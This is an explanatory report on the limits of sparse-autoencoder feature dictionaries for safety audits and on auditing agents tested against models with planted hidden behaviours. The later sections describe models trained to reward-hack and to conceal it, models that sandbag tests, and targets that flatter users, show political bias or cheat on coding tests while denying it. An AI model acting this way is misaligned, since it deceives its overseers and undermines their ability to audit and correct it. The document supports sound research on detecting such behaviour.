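| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small dictionary | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma Scope dictionary (for Gemma 2) | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

Multiple descriptions helped with neurons, at least when the researchers counted the best of the five, but not with dictionary features, where no method scored above 0.58. The 95% confidence interval for that score, from the Gemma dictionary, was 0.49 to 0.67, so the descriptions may have been no better than chance.

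These low scores may be partly due to the test. Dictionary features are inactive on most text, and the formula as written gives no credit when a feature is equally inactive on both passages. A broadly correct description could score badly if none of the ten new passages contained the exact wording that activates the feature. Still, an auditor who used such descriptions to predict when features activate would often be wrong.

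The largest Claude dictionary has about 12 million features that aren't dead, so even if descriptions improved until 99% were right, about 120,000 would still be wrong. Olah also questions whether people should trust an AI system to audit the safety of another. There may be ways around this, but Olah expects that many of them would make interpretability fail in the same cases as other safety methods. One compromise is to have AI do most of the work while people verify the important parts, but for enumerative safety, someone must first know which parts those are.

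### Strong and weak activations

A description based on a feature's strongest activations may not fit the weaker ones. As Chalmers notes, other bridges can also activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Kopf and colleagues found that the quality of descriptions was close to the usual level for the top quarter of activations and lower for the other three quarters. A label can therefore be accurate for the passages a person sees first in a feature browser and misleading for most of the others.

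One reply is that weak activations matter less, because the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, so a weakly active feature contributes little to the rebuilt activations. This is a good reason to label a feature by its strongest examples when summarising typical behaviour. It gives less support to claims about what a model will never do, because many weak contributions can add up.

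An auditor could also choose examples from the whole range of activations, as Templeton and colleagues do with the random samples in their browser. But Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, cite evidence that giving a language model extra context can make its explanations vaguer. They also argue that examples show only when a feature is active, not what would change if it weren't.

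Liu and Deng instead read a feature's effects from the model's weights. They multiply its direction by the matrix that turns activations into logits to see which tokens the feature makes more likely. A feature passes their test if its top ten tokens have similar spellings, the model treats those tokens as related, and the effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24% of features passed in one Gemma 2 model and 26% in another. Liu and Deng chose the cut-offs using the median feature at one layer, so these figures don't estimate how many features have a meaning. A feature that fails could represent something abstract or help determine which earlier words the model attends to.

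They then set some of the passing features to zero. In 88% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the model and layer, this changed the logit of the feature's top token more than removing a similar feature that had failed the test. The typical change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for the passing features and no more than 0.13 for the others. These results are much stronger evidence of what a feature does than a list of examples. However, the researchers tested each feature on the prompt that activated it most, so the experiment doesn't show what weak activations do.

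### Concepts, beliefs and goals

One of the features that passed Liu and Deng's test makes the tokens "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust" more likely. It is clearly related to trust, but an auditor who saw it active couldn't tell whether the model was treating someone as trustworthy. The philosopher David Chalmers makes a general objection of this kind in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he argues that researchers need to know more than which concepts are active.

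A feature dictionary lists a model's concepts but not how they fit together. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The auditor must know which complete thought, or proposition, the model is representing. They must also know the model's attitude to it, such as whether it is a belief, a goal or only a supposition for the sake of argument. A system that believes a war has started is very different from one that aims to start a war, even though both represent a war starting.

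A longer dictionary wouldn't solve this. With 34 million concepts there are about $10^{15}$ ordered pairs, and most propositions involve more than two concepts. Chalmers rules out the possibility that every proposition has its own feature. A dictionary is attractive because a million entries are enough to describe $10^{442}$ combinations, but it doesn't list those combinations, and much of what an auditor wants to know is in them.

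Chalmers sees ways to make progress. Some features may already represent more than a concept. One in Claude 3 Sonnet seems to indicate that a piece of code is unsafe, which is closer to a proposition, and another might encode the model's uncertainty. Researchers could also run a dictionary alongside a model, record the active features at every token, and then work out how the concepts combine. Chalmers cites Feng and colleagues, who trained small classifiers to identify names and countries in a model's activations and to detect which belong together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". The method recovers whole propositions, but only of types that the researchers chose in advance. Chalmers calls the method suggestive but far from open-ended, and it doesn't distinguish goals from beliefs.

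A list of concepts could still help rule out some behaviours. A model with no way to represent a particular chemical presumably can't plan to make it, whatever its goals are. This argument holds only if the list is complete, and it works best for narrow technical knowledge, because any capable model will have concepts such as lying and power. It also fails for behaviour that doesn't require the matching concept. As Chalmers points out, a system can be sycophantic without having any concept of sycophancy, so a model may still flatter its users even if the list has no sycophancy feature.

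## How much a feature dictionary leaves out

Researchers have no full list of a model's concepts to check a feature dictionary against, but they can take a short list of things the model demonstrably knows and count how many have a feature.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues ran this test on Claude 3 Sonnet. They prompted the model with a short phrase naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five features most active on the last token. Claude then described what each feature responds to, and a person judged whether any description singled out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing. A description that mentioned mid-20th century physicists "such as" Feynman would not count, while one that said "especially" Feynman would only just pass.

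Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19 of the 32, in the dictionary of 34 million features.

The true share may be somewhat higher, because the test misses a feature that ranks sixth or has a poor description. The dictionary also covers only one layer. But boroughs are an easy case, since each has a name and anyone can look up the full list. An auditor has no such list of the ways a model might mislead a user.

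### The frequency rule

Whether a concept gets a feature depends largely on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that one unambiguous word can express, and estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its word in text similar to the dictionaries' training data.

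The same pattern appeared in all three Claude dictionaries. Let $N$ be the number of live features, meaning those that aren't dead. A concept became more than 50% likely to have its own feature at a frequency slightly below

$$f_{50} \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

The largest dictionary has about 12 million live features, so its threshold is roughly one mention per 12 million tokens. The rule also gives the size of dictionary needed for a concept of frequency $f$. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens,

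$$N \approx \frac{1}{f} = \frac{1}{10^{-9}} = 10^9$$

That is a billion live features, about 83 times as many as in the largest Claude dictionary. At 45 seconds each, one person would need 12.5 million hours to read them. Even at this size, such a concept has only an even chance of getting a feature, so many equally rare concepts would still be missing.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that the rule is connected to Zipf's law, in which the $n$-th most frequent item has a frequency of about $c/n$ for some constant $c$. If a dictionary learns the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest of them has a frequency of about $c/N$, which fits the rule if $c$ is close to 1. Larger dictionaries probably also need more training text. If learning a concept takes a fixed number of occurrences, the amount of text needed grows in proportion to $N$.

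A concept without its own feature may still be present in the rebuilt activations. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for large non-capital cities and for places in New York State would together specify New York City. The model may represent the boroughs without their own features in the same way. Such combinations make the dictionary a better description of activations, but they don't help an auditor who reads one entry at a time, because no single entry represents the concept.

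### Dark matter

Another measure of completeness is the error in the dictionary's copy of the activations, which researchers call dark matter. In Claude 3 Sonnet, this error made up as much as 35% of the variation in activations. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that much of the error is systematic rather than random noise, which an auditor could perhaps ignore.

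"Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders" examines the error, the part of a model's activations that a feature dictionary fails to reconstruct. It uses public dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations from the Pile. A linear formula fitted to predict the error from the original activation accounted for 15% to 72% of the variation in the error on held-out activations, depending on the dictionary. A similar formula for the size of the error accounted for 70% to 95%. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

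The part of the error that the formula can't predict, the nonlinear error, is harder to remove. In the middle layers it stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features per token stayed the same. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the total unexplained share for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

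$$u(F) = 0.186 + 2.708\,F^{-0.317}$$

The formula gives 31% for $F = 16{,}384$ features, 22% for a million, and 19% for a billion. On this curve, no dictionary of the same kind would get below 18.6%. But Shi and colleagues stress that this limit is extrapolated beyond any measured size, and that nobody has proved such a limit exists for every method.

Engels and colleagues tested whether the nonlinear error consists of features that the dictionary hadn't learned. They trained one new autoencoder on the nonlinear part of the error and another on the linear part. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly less interpretable. The nonlinear part therefore probably contains fewer undiscovered features than the linear part. It still affects the model's output, because each part of the error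 worsened next-token predictions roughly in proportion to its size.

Attempts to recover the missing information had modest success. A slower but more accurate way of choosing the active features reduced the total unexplained variation by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Dictionaries for earlier parts of the network could predict 6% to 10% of the total error.

Specialised dictionaries leave out less than general ones. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on clinical text with general ones for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. The specialised dictionaries left a smaller error, and less of it was linearly predictable. A general dictionary apparently has too few features for any one field. An auditor worried about medical advice could therefore train a medical dictionary, but would need to know in advance which subject to examine.

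The unexplained share of the activations is also a poor guide to how much of the model's behaviour is unexplained. In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues isolated the part of a concept's representation most closely tied to the words the model might produce, which typically held only 6% to 7% of the variation. When they swapped this part for the same part of another concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest of the representation did so in only 5%. Shi and colleagues know of no replication, but the result suggests that a dictionary could rebuild over 90% of a representation and still miss most of what affects the output.

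Some researchers therefore measure the computation that the dictionary misses instead. They trace how features influence one another from prompt to output, and record how much of that influence passes through the unexplained error. The table gives results from several kinds of test, which can't be compared directly because they use different units.

| Model | Measure | Share left out |
|---|---|---|
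| Claude 3 Sonnet | London boroughs | About 40% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Variation in middle-layer activations | Up to 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Variation in one layer, at the fitted limit | 18.6% |
| An 18-layer model | Paths from prompt to output, weighted by strength | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Prompts for which the traced explanation satisfied the researchers | About 75% |

### Splitting and absorption

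All these figures depend on there being a correct list of features that the dictionary partly copies, and it isn't clear that there is one. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in the smallest Claude dictionary, two in the middle one, and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and it may be harmless if the model really distinguishes eleven aspects of the city.

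But splitting can also occur when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe an artificial dataset, made by Makelov and colleagues, with two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed features scored better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two features. A larger number of features is therefore not evidence that the model has more concepts.

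A more serious problem for audits is feature absorption, where a general feature fails to activate in specific cases. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a feature that seems to respond to US cities but stays inactive for New York and Detroit, which have features of their own.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the model represents New York by adding two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for "US city" and one for "New York". A dictionary that uses a feature for each has a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. It could instead give the New York feature the combined direction, which has length $\sqrt{2}$, and leave the city feature inactive. The copy would be just as accurate, and the penalty would fall to about 1.41. An auditor who read the strongest examples of the city feature would see a good feature for US cities and have no reason to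 suspect exceptions such as New York.

Shi and colleagues report a feature in Gemma 2 2B that responded to words beginning with S, but not to "short", which had its own feature. Removing the "short" feature at that word reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 logits, while removing any other feature changed it by less than 0.5. The "short" feature had evidently absorbed the spelling information. Across many dictionaries, average absorption rates reached about 35%, and were higher in larger and sparser ones. These rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand, so absorption may be more or less common for other concepts.

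### Hedging and the wrong sparsity

Smaller dictionaries reduce absorption, but a dictionary with too few features mixes related concepts into one feature, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. They studied a one-feature dictionary trained on data with two features. The general feature occurred alone in 30% of cases, and the specific feature occurred only alongside it, in another 10%.

If the dictionary's single feature points exactly along the general direction, the average squared error is 0.1, because the copy lacks the specific feature in a tenth of cases. If the feature tilts about 17 degrees towards the specific direction, the error falls to about 0.07. Training therefore favours the tilted feature, which matches neither concept. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because tilting the feature doesn't make it active more often.

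To look for hedging in language models, the researchers trained dictionaries with between 128 and 65,536 features. They then added 64 features to each dictionary and continued training it, along with a copy that had no added features. If the old features had contained traces of the concepts that the new ones took over, the old ones should shift along the new directions. They did, by more than chance would explain. The shift appeared in every dictionary but was far larger in those with 4,096 features or fewer. Absorption gets worse as dictionaries grow and hedging gets worse as they shrink, so changing the size alone can't remove both.

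The limit on how many features can be active at once can cause similar mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested this on data generated from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. A dictionary limited to 11 active features learned all 50 correctly. Every feature was a mixture when the limit was 5, while many were still correct when it was 18.

The error in the copy didn't reveal the problem. A perfectly correct dictionary restricted to 5 active features had an error of 4.88, against 2.73 for the mixed-up dictionary trained under that limit, so someone choosing between the two by accuracy would discard the correct one.

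For language models, nobody knows how many features should be active at once, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the features' directions overlap. Features that mix the same concepts point in similar directions. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap rose sharply below about 200 active features, and dictionaries with about 200 were also the best at detecting known concepts. Many public dictionaries, including some in the Qwen collection, have fewer than 100 active features. The right number may differ between models and layers, and the researchers consider their measure better for ruling out bad settings than for finding the best one.

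### Different runs and sizes

According to Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, a correct list of features would have to be unique, complete and atomic (no entry could be broken into smaller ones). They call such a list canonical.

A simple way to test whether a dictionary is unique is to train it twice from different random starting points, or seeds. Leask and colleagues did this with dictionaries of 3,072 features for GPT-2 Small, and 94% of the features in one had a close match in the other, according to Shi and colleagues. Agreement was also high for some methods of extracting concepts from image classifiers, though other studies have found larger differences between seeds.

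The features that don't recur may be less important. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict text. The unstable ones had weak effects and mostly responded to rare details of wording. Leaving them out may matter little in a summary of the model's typical behaviour, but an auditor looking for a backdoor may need them, because the backdoor's trigger may be a rare detail of wording.

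Leask and colleagues tested completeness by adding features from one dictionary to a smaller one for the same activations. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. An added feature improves the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations if it contributes new information, but worsens it if it duplicates existing information, which is then counted twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary generally improved the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were in this group. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure" and had no counterpart among the 768 features of the smallest dictionary.

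To test whether the features were atomic, they trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary itself. It rebuilt each of the 49,152 feature directions from about four entries in a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, Germany and astronomy, among others. When a language model was shown the entries for a feature, it picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

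The sparsity penalty may again explain this. A model might represent three colours and three shapes with six features. A large dictionary can instead learn the nine combinations, such as "blue square", which adds no new concepts but describes each object with one active feature rather than two.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a canonical list of features, and advise researchers to choose the size that suits their task. Their evidence that features can be broken down is weaker than their evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, and Leask's team didn't test whether the model itself uses the smaller parts, as Shi and colleagues note.

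### Curved families of features

Some concepts may not suit a list of separate directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studies concepts that vary continuously, such as temperature, colour and age. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept's values lie along a curve or curved surface, called a manifold. Moving the activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next changed the model's predictions smoothly, so the shape seems to affect behaviour.

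A dictionary could represent a curve with a few features that together span the space it lies in, but none of the five kinds of autoencoder the researchers trained did so. Each used many overlapping features that responded to parts of the curve. For the curve representing years, most autoencoders learned some features that respond to the last digit, and so become active every ten years, and others that respond to the decade. An auditor reading these features one by one might never realise that they describe a single quantity.

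This could also explain why dictionaries differ between runs, since there are many equally good ways to cut a curve into pieces. To put the pieces back together, Bhalla and colleagues looked for families of features that tend to be active together or to exclude one another. They recovered the families for temperature and colour, and found one they hadn't been looking for, which represents how uncertain scientific measurements are. They describe the method as a workaround, because many features belong partly to several families.

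The interpretation of the curves isn't settled. Shi and colleagues cite work showing that a model could produce a similar circle for the months by compressing twelve related one-dimensional features. If models do this, the list of directions might be right, and the curve might be a side effect of the compression.

### A theory of atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the strongest recent argument that a correct list of features exists. They assume that a model builds each activation from a small number of features, that the features can be read back from the activation, and that they occur in sufficiently varied combinations. They then prove that the list is unique in the sense that any shorter list that describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features at once.

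Real dictionaries are much too small to hold the full list, so the researchers also prove what a small dictionary should contain. Number the true features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that feature $i$ is active. A well-trained dictionary with room for $m$ features should recover feature $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

where $M$ is the total number of features and $C$ is a constant. The sum measures how often the features that don't fit are active. Common features should therefore appear first and remain as the dictionary grows, which fits the frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet.

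Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for tasks such as search. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while most PCA components fitted to the same collections had no match.

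If the theory is right, general features lost through splitting should also return in larger dictionaries. One feature, for words beginning with "a", got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features, so splitting may largely result from enforcing too much sparsity, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest.

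These findings are a good reason not to dismiss features as arbitrary products of training, but they are weaker evidence that anyone could list every feature. Embedding models don't write text, and about 30% of the features in the test did not persist. Even if the theory is right, a dictionary of any practical size holds only the most common features, while an auditor often needs the rare ones.

### Improve the list, or use it for discovery

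One response to these problems is to look for better units. In their study of curved families, Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, argue that future methods should treat whole geometric objects as the basic units of interpretability. The collections that Google DeepMind and Alibaba's Qwen team released in late 2025 and 2026 still consist of single directions.

Better methods can reduce how much a dictionary leaves out. The 39% of paths that ran through unexplained error in the 18-layer model were measured with a dictionary whose features could span several layers. According to Shi and colleagues, separate dictionaries for each layer, with the same total number of features, left out 63%.

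A more radical option is to split the model's weights instead of its activations, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* does. If the pieces add up to the original weights, they include whatever produces a rare behaviour, even if that behaviour never occurs in the researchers' sample of text. But auditors must still work out what each piece does, and because weights can be divided in many ways, they must also show that the chosen division is the right one.

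The other response is to give up on completeness and use dictionaries to discover things nobody had thought to look for. One reason to do this is that dictionaries are often not the best tool for concepts researchers can already name. Shi and colleagues cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues, who trained simple classifiers to detect known concepts in a model's activations. Classifiers that used dictionary features did worse on average than ordinary ones, including when examples were scarce or mislabeled. Another comparison found that dictionaries were also uncompetitive at steering a model towards a chosen concept.

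An ordinary classifier, though, needs someone to choose the concept and supply examples. Researchers can use a dictionary to find concepts without doing either, as they did with the family of features for scientific uncertainty. Gaps in the dictionary matter much less when it is used to find concepts. If it has features for only 60% of the boroughs, those features are still useful, and a researcher can check each one separately. But an auditor can conclude very little from failing to find a feature.

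Even a discovery with a plausible description needs checking, because people readily see patterns that mean nothing. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study in which people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated random directions in BERT, an early language model. They found a pattern in 82% of cases, compared with 14% for sentences chosen at random. Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. In a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, dictionaries with some parameters left at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, close to the 0.90 scored by fully trained ones.

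## Agents that investigate models, and how often they find planted behaviours

A feature dictionary can provide thousands of things to check about a model, but somebody still has to run the experiments. Auditing agents automate this work. They are language models given tools and instructions to find out how another model, the target, behaves or works. An agent decides what to look at and when to stop, so its report covers only what it chose to investigate.

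*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham et al., 2024) describes MAIA, an early agent of this kind for vision models. MAIA looks up the photographs that most activate a unit, proposes an explanation, and then generates or edits pictures to test it. If the photographs all showed dogs on grass, for example, MAIA could generate a dog on sand and an empty lawn to see which of them activated the unit. The researchers tested MAIA on artificial units built to respond to known things, and its descriptions were comparable to those of human experts.

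### How an investigation proceeds

Agents that study language models work in the same way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built one from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. They had trained one of its targets to be sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. A successful investigation went roughly as follows:

1. The agent used a tool based on a feature dictionary, which showed active features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government.
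2. It formed the hypothesis that the target had unusual views on AI policy.
3. It questioned the target about AI policy and adjusted its questions in response to the answers.
4. The answers revealed a bias against regulation that was specific to AI, and the agent reported this.

An agent can follow up on an odd answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions, but it has no record of what remains to be checked. If it stops after an hour, it can list only what it has tried, whereas an ImageNet labeller who stops halfway knows which 500 classes are left.

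The auditing tool Petri divides the work among three models. Fronsdal, Gupta and colleagues released it at Anthropic in 2025. A second version followed in 2026, with new scenarios and better measures to keep targets from recognising that they are in a test. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) explains how Petri works. An auditor model invents a scenario and plays every part except the target's, writing the user's messages and the contents of any file the target opens. A judge model then reads the whole conversation and scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour in question, by default from 1 to 10.

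Each Petri audit starts from a short instruction, called a seed, that sets the topic. Sheshadri and colleagues used 106 default seeds, which mostly concern high-stakes opportunities for sabotage and were not meant to cover every worrying behaviour. An auditor can write more seeds, perhaps drawing on other researchers' taxonomies of behaviour, but the audit still covers only the topics someone has listed.

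### Why researchers plant behaviours

An agent that reports no problems may have missed some. Researchers can measure how often agents miss problems by training a behaviour into a test model, keeping it secret from the agent, and counting how often the agent finds it. MAIA's artificial units served the same purpose.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether human auditors could find a planted objective in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task properly, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

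This result shows that an audit can succeed, but three successes in four attempts are too few to give a reliable hit rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The teams also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer. In another 2025 exercise, by Taylor, Black and colleagues, auditors had to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' inputs and outputs alone was not enough.

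Later in 2025, Bricken, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human teams with auditing agents, which investigated the model that had the reward-hacking objective. An agent starts each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. But results from a single target don't show how well agents would find a different behaviour.

### AuditBench

AuditBench has 56 targets. Sheshadri and colleagues made each one by training Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, to show one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular situations. For instance, one is giving only positive feedback to people from Anthropic, and another is favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

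The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour. Two learned it from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other two learned it from 40,000 synthetic documents describing fictional evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. The researchers then trained one model in each pair moderately against admitting to the behaviour, and the other more strongly. All 56 target models showed their behaviour more than the original Llama model did.

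In each run, the agent investigated a target until it had written 25,000 tokens and then gave ten guesses about the planted behaviour. The run counted as a success if a judge model rated any of the ten correct. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each target with each of 13 sets of tools, for 11,648 runs.

Every agent could chat with the target, and most had one other tool. Three of these tools change how the target produces text. In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a question. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's reply. The researchers tested each in a basic form, where the agent thought of its own inputs, and in an expanded form, where another model generated many varied inputs at once.

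| Tool, in addition to chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, expanded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, expanded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, expanded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Basic form of any of these three | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Steering means adding a direction to the target's activations, in this case one meant to make the target more honest. It did harm because the steered targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults.

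Tools that read the target's activations helped with some targets but were less effective than the expanded prompting tools. Feature dictionaries made little difference on average but helped in some cases. For one version of the target that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the dictionary and 15 with expanded text completion.

### Documents and demonstrations

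How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered at least as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on targets trained on documents and moderately trained not to admit the behaviour, but in only 22.2% on targets trained on demonstrations and more strongly trained not to admit it. On these harder targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

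The best tool shows the same difference. Expanded text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained targets. Since its overall rate was 58.0% and all four groups were the same size, its average on the demonstration-trained targets must have been

$$\frac{4 \times 58.0 - 86.6 - 82.6}{2} \approx 31.4\%$$

A likely reason is that the documents contain a written description of the behaviour. When a tool makes the target continue a piece of text, the target may produce something similar to its training documents, and the agent can read the description there. A target trained on demonstrations was given examples of the behaviour but no description, so the agent has to provoke the behaviour and recognise it. This explanation is supported by the fact that document-trained targets also disclosed their behaviour more readily, even after training against disclosure.

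Nobody knows which kind of target is more like a commercial model with a real flaw, because commercial models learn both from documents, including many about AI, and from training on their own replies. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore advise testing tools on many kinds of target. They also warn that planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find, because such narrow training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's internals. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might be more spread out. However, the agent was a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might have found more.

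### Evidence that the agents didn't use

The agents often failed even when they had a useful tool or the relevant evidence. In two-thirds of the runs where they had the basic form of text completion, they never used it. When they used prefilling, they often started the target's response with words it would probably have produced anyway.

A tool could also distract the agents. Those that read summaries of Petri conversations questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised.

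In other cases, the agents misread the evidence. One target cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The feature dictionary showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating. Another target becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

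Recognising the right explanation is much easier than coming up with it, so a tool that works well in isolation may add little to an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It particularly affects feature dictionaries, because a feature is useful only to an auditor who realises what it could mean.

The agent also found different behaviours with different set-ups. With Petri's conversations, it identified the target that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it identified the target that withholds information when users might harm animals more often with chat, in 60 runs compared with 37 for Petri. An auditor would therefore find more by running both kinds of audit separately and pooling the reports, as with the two ImageNet audits that flagged different classes.

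### How background material changes the findings

Audit results can also differ when the target and tools stay the same. Slater and colleagues used Petri to audit models on coding tasks and changed only the background material the auditor could read. The auditors were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.5, and the targets were Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

The auditors tried to elicit three behaviours: following harmful instructions that appear among ordinary tasks, supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user, and reward hacking on impossible coding tasks. One group of auditors got no extra material. A second group could browse the code of a real program that checks database scripts for security problems, because earlier work had found that real code makes the scenarios more realistic. A third group could read transcripts of the target model taking an existing test for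 a similar behaviour.

The material had a large effect on reward hacking. The table shows the average scores given by three judge models, and nearly every average is based on 20 audits.

| Auditor and target | No material | Real code | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok, DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok, Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

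To estimate the overall effects, the researchers fitted a model in which the probability that an audit's score $Y$ is at most $k$ is

$$P(Y \le k) = \sigma(\theta_k - \beta_r - \gamma_p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability, $\theta_k$ is a threshold for the score $k$, $\beta_r$ is the effect of the material and $\gamma_p$ is the effect of the pair of models. The odds ratio $e^{\beta_r}$ is the factor by which the material multiplies the odds of a score above any given level. It was 24.7 for the transcripts (95% confidence interval 12.4 to 49.2) and 0.28 for the code (0.15 to 0.52). If 10% of audits scored above 5 without any material, these ratios would raise that to about 73% with the transcripts and lower it to about 3% with the code.

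Most of the improvement probably came from the abstract of the paper that introduced the test, which was supplied with the transcripts. When the researchers supplied the abstract alone, the scores rose almost as much. Reading about how other people had studied reward hacking apparently gave the auditors better ideas. Without the abstract, GPT-5.6 Sol had found almost no reward hacking in either target, so its low scores reflected its own lack of ideas more than the targets' good behaviour.

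The effect of the code is harder to interpret, and Slater and colleagues leave open why the scores fell. The code may have made the auditors less inventive by tying them to one setting. Alternatively, the targets may cheat less when a task looks real, in which case the lower scores would be closer to how they behave in actual use. When Grok was the auditor, the judges did rate the scenarios with the code as more realistic, and the scores also fell most.

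The effects also varied between experiments. When the researchers repeated the reward-hacking audits with another team's seeds and a larger collection of code, the code lowered the scores for three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours. The researchers left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the analysis for harmful instructions because its provider's safeguards blocked many of the audits.

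The results also depended on the auditor. With no extra material, the two targets' sycophancy scores were 2.4 points apart when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor and 5.1 points apart when Grok was. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on the results of any one. Their judges agreed only moderately, with scores between 0.63 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and no human judges checked them.

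### From planted behaviours to real ones

A developer who audits a new model wants to know what to conclude if the audit finds nothing. Suppose the developer believes there is a 20% chance that the model has one serious hidden behaviour, and that the audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds such a behaviour with probability $h$, then the chance that the behaviour is there after all is

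$$P(\text{present} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{0.2\,(1-h)}{0.2\,(1-h) + 0.8}$$

With a hit rate of 87%, which expanded text completion achieved on its easiest targets, the chance falls from 20% to about 3%. With a hit rate of 22%, the average on the hardest targets, it falls only to about 16%. Both rates come from AuditBench, and the developer cannot know which is closer to the rate for the new model. If the agent would never think to test for that kind of behaviour, $h$ is close to zero and the audit provides almost no reassurance.

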